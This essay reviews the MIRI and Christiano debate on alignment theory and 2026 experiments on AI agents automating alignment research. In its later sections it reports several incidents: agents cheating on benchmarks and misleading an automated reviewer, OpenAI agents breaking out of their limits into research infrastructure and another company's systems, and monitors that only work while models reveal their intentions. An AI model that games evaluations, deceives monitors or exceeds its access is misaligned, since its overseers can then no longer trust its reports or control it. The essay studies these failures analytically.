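Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to a general audience in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding of AI. They emphasise that engineers grow modern AI systems by training them, without knowing how the systems work inside. They also reject plans to have AI solve the alignment problem, because they think an AI capable of solving it would be too intelligent to trust.

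These are recognisably the arguments of 2017, with less logic and a different recommendation. MIRI's fundraising in 2026 followed the same priorities.

### Christiano at OpenAI

Christiano spent these years trying to make his approach work on actual systems. He told 80,000 Hours that his job at OpenAI combined writing code, running experiments and thinking about which abilities an aligned AI would need 5, 10 or 20 years later. By then he called his version of amplification "iterated amplification", in which the person training a system uses several copies of it as assistants, and the copies do more of the overseeing as they improve.

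In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested this in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. The AI learned to solve small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, without anyone supplying the final answers. This was evidence that the training loop could work. But the researchers already knew how to divide each problem into easier ones, and the main doubt about amplification was whether anyone could do that for difficult, open-ended thinking.

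In the same interview, Christiano explained why competitiveness mattered to him. MIRI envisioned success as one careful project getting far enough ahead to spend a long time on safety. Christiano thought it much more likely that when the first developers built powerful AI, others would have systems almost as good, leaving the developers little room to be selective about how they used their own. He therefore didn't consider a safe design that needed a large lead much of a solution.

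In August 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts how his views differed from MIRI's. One difference concerned the case where people build an aligned AI that later builds another AI that wants to destroy everything. MIRI would count this as part of the problem it had to solve. Christiano considered it the first AI's responsibility and said, "That's not my job."

Christiano was relying on much the same arguments he had made for inheritance in 2014. The AI facing that decision would be much smarter than today's researchers and would know far more about the system it was building. He wanted to leave the next generation of intelligent beings, which he expected to be mostly AIs, in roughly as good a position as the people who built them had been in.

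Christiano argued that theoretical work could be deferred, but he was more optimistic about it than MIRI's staff, who said it had to come first. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, so thoroughly that no extra engineering would be needed. He guessed that MIRI's staff would put the chance above zero but low.

Christiano based this partly on his old view that clearly stated problems are usually either solvable or provably impossible. He thought many of the solvable ones take a year of effort, many of the rest take 10 or 100 years, and few take much more. He was therefore not convinced when MIRI inferred from early failures that alignment was extremely hard. But this argument works best for clearly stated problems, and MIRI wanted deconfusion because nobody could yet state the alignment problem clearly.

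Christiano and MIRI also drew different lessons from evolution. MIRI took it as a warning that a search process can produce minds with goals of their own. Christiano imagined breeding an animal slightly smarter than a human, selecting for docility and friendliness throughout, and thought this might well work. MIRI replied that the animal might not stay friendly after a radical change in its intelligence or situation. Christiano didn't see why it would need to, since he only wanted it to help breed the next, slightly smarter animal.

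Christiano took some technical objections more seriously. In adversarial training, developers search for situations in which a system behaves badly and train it on them. But a system might misbehave only when it sees something that is easy to recognise and very hard to produce, such as the factors of a huge number. Its developers could never create that situation, so they could not train the behaviour away. Christiano hoped they could solve this problem by inspecting the network's internal workings or by verifying its behaviour more generally. He said MIRI considered both ideas hopeless, and he did not understand why it was so sure.

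### A theory of trained networks

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that started with theoretical research. Its first major report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, appeared that December. The report describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out what happened, but the people watching the screen still see a diamond.

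The obvious solution is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and reward it for correct answers in cases where people know the truth. But in those cases, the AI would earn the same reward whether it reported what it knows or predicted what a person looking at the screen would believe. Predicting people's beliefs gives wrong answers only when people are wrong, which is when they most need an honest answer. ARC wanted a training method that would reliably make the AI report what it knows.

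Inheritance requires something like this because an AI system that has taken over alignment research will sometimes know that a theory is flawed or a successor is unsafe, and people must be able to get it to tell them.

In December 2022, in a discussion published by the AI safety company Conjecture, Christiano illustrated the same problem using one AI that makes plans and another that helps people judge them. Both could be parts of one network and learn from the same data. He said his work concerned cases where the part that makes plans implicitly understands a plan's consequences, but the part that helps people judge the plan doesn't use that knowledge in its answers.

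ARC's second line of research was a theory of heuristic arguments, which are explanations less certain than proofs. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced it in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The basic idea is to assume that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

For example, suppose a network gives dangerous advice only when two internal signals are on together, and each is on for one input in 1,000. A heuristic argument would first give an estimate of one input in a million. If someone then found that the same feature of the input switches on both signals, the estimate would rise to as much as one in 1,000. A correct proof never needs this kind of revision, but few people expect to find manageable proofs about what a large network will do.

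Such arguments might also help with the stolen diamond. Researchers would look for an explanation of why the cameras normally show a diamond and treat any new case that did not fit the explanation as a warning.

The subject overlaps with HRAD because it involves logical uncertainty, one of HRAD's four topics and one that Christiano had worked on with MIRI. A network's weights completely determine how often the two signals come on together, so anyone uncertain about that frequency is uncertain about a mathematical fact that takes too long to work out.

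HRAD researchers start with an ideal agent and ask how it should reason, whereas Christiano and his colleagues at ARC started with an already trained network and asked why it behaves as it does. Their method would have to work even if the network reasoned badly or was not an agent at all. HRAD would give engineers a standard to use when designing a system, while ARC's theory would give them something to run on each system they had trained, preferably without putting them far behind careless competitors. In Rice and Manheim's classification, ARC's approach is closest to the "prediction" case, which they had found nobody at MIRI defending.

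Christiano had always regarded aligning the first system as the hard part, and ARC's theory was meant to help with that, so this work doesn't show that he had adopted MIRI's view. But it counts against the idea that deferring HRAD means doing without theory.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Two weeks after "AGI Ruin", Christiano published "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer". He agreed with much of it, including that the risk of disaster was substantial and that people would eventually have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he expected researchers to learn a lot before then from experiments and failures with weaker systems, as they do in other fields.

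Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about when AI would become useful for alignment research. He expected AI systems to be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose improvements well before they were catastrophically dangerous. By the time they could double the speed of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He conceded that this would not solve the problem, since machines might fail where humans had failed. But he thought it undermined the argument that alignment research would have no hope of keeping up with self-improving AI.

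This depends on how easily people can check the help they get. Christiano thought that evaluating a research idea is usually much easier than coming up with it, while Yudkowsky thought that people could not tell good alignment research from bad even when humans produced it. Neither claim is true of all alignment research. Engineers can often test a proposed training method quickly, but the reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016 show how badly well-qualified people can disagree about whether a piece of theory matters.

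In the discussion that Conjecture published, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture raised another difficulty, which is that an aligned AI may build or become part of a larger system that nobody has aligned. Christiano called this passing the buck. He argued that if alignment is hard only because the aligned AI will have trouble aligning something else, someone must eventually explain what that trouble is. He added that the people and AI systems judging a plan should consider how it would affect later alignment. Alfour replied that such consequences get harder to see as systems become more complex. Christiano's answer therefore requires the evaluators to have access to what the planning system knows, and ARC was trying to solve the problem of giving them that access.

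Christiano predicted that AI companies would put between 5 and 50 per cent of their investment into alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. If deceptive AI was going to be a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in the laboratory first. In a typical bad case, he expected concern about the risks to delay AI by one or two years, and he thought longer delays would be difficult for political and institutional reasons. MIRI soon adopted a strategy that depended on a much longer delay.

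MIRI and Christiano were closer on policy. In October 2023 Christiano wrote that a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause in AI development would reduce the risk further than even very good safety commitments by AI companies. He supported such commitments because a pause would have significant downsides and be politically hard to achieve, and he did not want it to be the only option.

In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. MIRI reported the appointment in the same newsletter that announced the departure of its agent foundations team. He made his fullest public statements about deferral before taking that job, so they are poor evidence of what he thinks about the AI systems of 2026.

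### The two paths compared

| Question | MIRI | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| What must people understand first? | The inner workings of the first AGI (2017); enough to justify ending a halt (2024) | Enough to align the first systems and learn what they know (2021–2022) |
| Will they understand it in time? | "Very possible" (2018); very unlikely without a halt (2024) | At least a one in three chance of a full solution on paper (2019) |
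| Can people align trained networks? | Too opaque in practice (2018) | Quite possibly, and his theory is about them |
| Who finishes the theory? | People in a stable period (2017); enhanced humans, for Soares and Yudkowsky (2024) | Aligned AI systems (2014, 2019) |
| How competitive must safe AI be? | Able to do a few decisive tasks, for a project with a lead (2017) | About as good as unaligned AI (2018–2019) |
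| Should governments halt AI? | Yes, for a very long time (2024) | A global pause would reduce risk, but should not be the only option (2023) |

MIRI, like Christiano, had expected people to build capable AI without the theory, so companies' success in doing this by training neural networks doesn't show that Christiano won, though people often tell the history that way. They also point to MIRI's closure of the team that worked on the theory, but MIRI said it let the team go because time was short. A theory can be necessary and still arrive too late, so the closure is better evidence against MIRI's hopes of 2018 than against its claim of 2014.

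Christiano worked on theory at ARC, but nothing in its programme required a solution to decision theory or a proof that an agent can trust its successor, the parts of HRAD he had proposed to leave to AI systems. MIRI's supporters would therefore be oversimplifying if they said he had discovered that he needed theory after all. Nor had ARC published a general method for getting a network to report what it knows by the time he left for the government. He had put the chance of success at one in three, and without that success he could not claim that his kind of theory had replaced MIRI's.

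The largest change was in MIRI's view of what people could achieve before AGI. In 2018 it was hiring engineers to resolve the confusion quickly, but by 2024 its two best-known researchers wanted to leave alignment to people more intelligent than themselves. Christiano's stated position on who should finish the theory hardly changed between 2014 and 2022. The two sides still disagree about whether an AI system can be good enough at this research to help and still be weak or honest enough for people to use safely.

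## Have AI systems been able to take over alignment research?

In July 2023 OpenAI adopted a version of inheritance as a company goal. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

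OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had been given lower priority than products. Nobody had built the automated researcher by then, so the team's end is weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research. It suggests that a company may not give this work the priority that the plan assumes.

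In its best-known experiment, from December 2023, the team used a weak AI model to train a stronger one. The weak model stood in for people who have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Leike later joined Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, and researchers there gave this problem to AI systems to solve.

### Repairing failures that people can measure

In this "weak-to-strong" problem, researchers score a training method by the fraction it closes of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model could get 80, a method that reaches 75 closes 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

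Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, each with its own workspace and a shared forum for results. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days (800 hours of combined work), at a cost of about $18,000.

Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training systems. Anthropic tested only one method there and used a simple scoring method, so the failure may not mean much. Some of the copies also cheated. One ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually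 correct.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger test on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to users' false beliefs), and following instructions hidden in the data a model reads. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the others' findings, wrote a short paper describing a new method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate evaluator.

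The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on test data. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They scored the rest by the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53 per cent.

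For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an automated tool that uses simulated conversations to try to elicit misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven with their best method, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

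The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, and because the agents' result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic reports in its own summary that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and six human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average, and the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

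Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. So once people have chosen a failure and a good way to measure it, current agents may not need them to choose the method. But the agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique published in 2023.

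Another experiment looks much like inheritance. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that version had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Christiano had imagined a sequence of such steps, with each system training a more capable successor. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve this same Petri audit score, which covered only the ten failures. The successor was also barely more capable than the agent, scoring 158 on a general index of AI capabilities against the agent's 156. And Anthropic could compare the result with the finished Opus 4.8, whereas a really new successor would have no finished version to compare it with.

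### When the agent has to choose the approach

An agent can use a benchmark to check whether it is making progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents do without one. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

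For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra money for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The human organisers fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. AI systems had already been getting better at this side of research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they could reproduce about 20 per cent of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024, and had more or less mastered it fifteen months later.

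The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the original authors', but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

An automated reviewer then rejected every draft and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims, without reconsidering the approach. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

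Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, Kirgis and colleagues released the material for one paper so that others could judge it. They also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better. But knowing when to give up a whole approach is especially important in HRAD, where MIRI reached logical induction only after its methods for two separate parts of good reasoning turned out to conflict.

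A much larger experiment found a similar weakness. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that chose their own hypotheses within broad themes and produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. Their work scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour and clarity, but lower for novelty and significance. Of the agents' studies, 20 per cent introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. Twenty per cent is still a fair number, but the category includes new methods as well as new concepts, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent found a new way to think about a subject.

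### How much research have the companies automated?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

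By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human worked, though a day of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than a day of a person's. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

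Anthropic published a different measure later that month. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company's index rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work. In August, 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

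Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. That is probably better than asking staff for their impressions, as Anthropic did for an earlier risk report. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the staff survey in that report gave "little evidence" about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed it.

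Neither company's headline figure separates alignment from work that makes AI more capable. Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in one week of July, or about 12 per cent of the computing used for AI-driven research. This is some reason to worry that automation will speed up capabilities more than safety. The percentages are a very poor measure of theoretical work, because research in decision theory needs hardly any computing power.

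### Repairs, proofs and concepts

Alignment research includes at least three kinds of work, and AI systems could be very good at one and poor at another.

Anthropic's experiments tested the kind of alignment research that fixes a measured failure. Someone has already decided what counts as sycophancy, for example, and built tests for it, and the agent looks for training that improves the score. AI systems can now do this well, at least on small models and common failures.

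Proving a stated theorem is also a clear task, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. AI systems are good at mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students, and models have improved since. Some of the remaining HRAD work is of this kind. For example, researchers would like to know under what conditions an agent's errors about its future choices shrink to zero as it learns. Once they had written down the assumptions, an AI system could look for a proof.

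Finding the right concepts comes before either of these, and it makes up most of HRAD. When MIRI began work on logical uncertainty, nobody could have given an AI system the theorem to prove, because there was no good definition of what it means to reason well under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and his colleagues could state and prove their theorems about logical induction only after they thought of judging a reasoner by whether traders could exploit its probabilities.

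The experiments by Anthropic and by Kirgis and colleagues did not include any HRAD problems. Their results on open-ended work are discouraging for anyone who hoped to hand HRAD over to AI systems in 2026, but the evidence is indirect. Research on language models usually requires experiments, and the agents' worst mistakes included trusting small experiments. A system might reason better about pure theory, or it might do worse because it would have no experimental results to check its reasoning against.

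### Did early failures show people which theory they needed?

Dewey had expected some failures to appear early enough to show alignment researchers that they needed a better theory. Many failures were visible in 2026, and the most serious involved agents at AI companies that acted outside the limits their developers had set. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI found its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that they had also broken into another company's systems.

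The first part of Dewey's prediction therefore came true. People found serious failures before AI was powerful enough to take control from them, and they responded. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. It also strengthened the barriers around its research systems, extended its monitoring and began to require better evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

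These are lessons about training, security and regulation. In OpenAI's account, nobody attributes the failures to a missing theory of logical uncertainty, decision theory or successor trust. Dewey had warned that early failures might have no clear connection to HRAD.

Someone who thinks HRAD is unnecessary can argue that people could understand the incidents well enough to act without HRAD. A supporter of MIRI can reply that engineers look for the causes they know how to fix. Agents that break out of their limits fit MIRI's 2017 prediction about extreme solutions fairly well. But MIRI never showed how HRAD would prevent such behavior, so the incidents support its warning about AI much more than its choice of research.

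Critics of the companies have mostly asked for other remedies too. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the commentator thezvi complains that many people at Anthropic believe "all the problems are prosaic" and expect to muddle through by being well organised. This is close to MIRI's old complaint, but thezvi mainly asks for a stronger safety culture. So does David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned because he thought the companies were not being nearly careful enough.

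The incidents also show that a warning may give researchers little time. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent, but they offset about 85 per cent of the fall by using other models. If a failure reveals that people need a new theory, they will need a long pause to develop it, and restricting one model may not provide that.

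Waiting for failures works best when researchers can see them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what they were doing. The monitor caught them partly because they wrote down their intentions as they reasoned. If a system hid its intentions better, researchers might measure a lower cheating rate even though the problem had become worse.

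### Could people trust the results?

One argument for relying on AI is that relying on human researchers looks unpromising. Even MIRI's leaders had stopped expecting agent foundations to produce significant results in time. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers in their study $150 an hour, while an AI agent cost about $4. If AI companies keep making their systems more capable, human researchers working alone may be unable to keep up.

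Anthropic also suggests that agents may not need very good judgement if they can try enough ideas. This worked on the weak-to-strong problem, where a server could score each attempt. It would be much harder in HRAD. Yudkowsky had told Open Philanthropy that the best ideas would look obvious afterwards. A thousand agents might therefore produce thousands of simple definitions, and people might have no reliable way to identify the few excellent ones. Anthropic expects the difficulty to move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

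A more promising suggestion is to use success on measurable problems to make progress on the others. Anthropic thinks that if agents found much better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one, people could use those methods to train AI systems to make vaguer judgments, such as whether a research project is worth doing. The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives this some support, because its automated reviewers found many of the right faults in the papers they reviewed. But both papers were bad, so the study didn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

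In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make the best case against relying on AI for alignment research. Their argument doesn't assume that the AIs doing the research are secretly working against people. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, people use the new generation to help assess its successor.

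The danger is an honest mistake that nobody notices. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future system has no clear standard of success, unlike proving a theorem, and human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has this problem too, but they expect it to be worse with AI, because training for human approval removes only the mistakes that people catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for.

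More evidence may not help if it all shares a flaw. Suppose five studies conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all five would be wrong if it were, the chance is at least one in 20. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

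The same could happen with a theory of successor trust. If all the agents started from a mistaken definition of trust, they could produce hundreds of correct proofs without making any successor safer. In most sciences, people would eventually find the mistake when they used the theory and it failed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't depend on this, because the failure might be a misaligned system that people have already released.

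Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. People could train AI systems on research that is easy to check and hope that good judgement carries over to research that isn't, or they could break hard judgements into pieces that people can check. The second approach is close to Christiano's amplification. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this kind are enough, because someone still has to combine the pieces and allow for errors the pieces share.

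This is a strong argument against letting AI systems decide when a successor is safe, but a weaker one against using them to develop theory, because people can study a proposed definition for years without building anything, if there is enough time. Researchers in agent foundations could use Kirgis and colleagues' method to test whether an AI system can produce ideas they respect. They would give it the question behind one of their own unpublished papers and grade what it wrote. The test would not show whether those ideas would make AI safer, which MIRI and Open Philanthropy's reviewers could not agree on in 2016, when humans had written all the papers.
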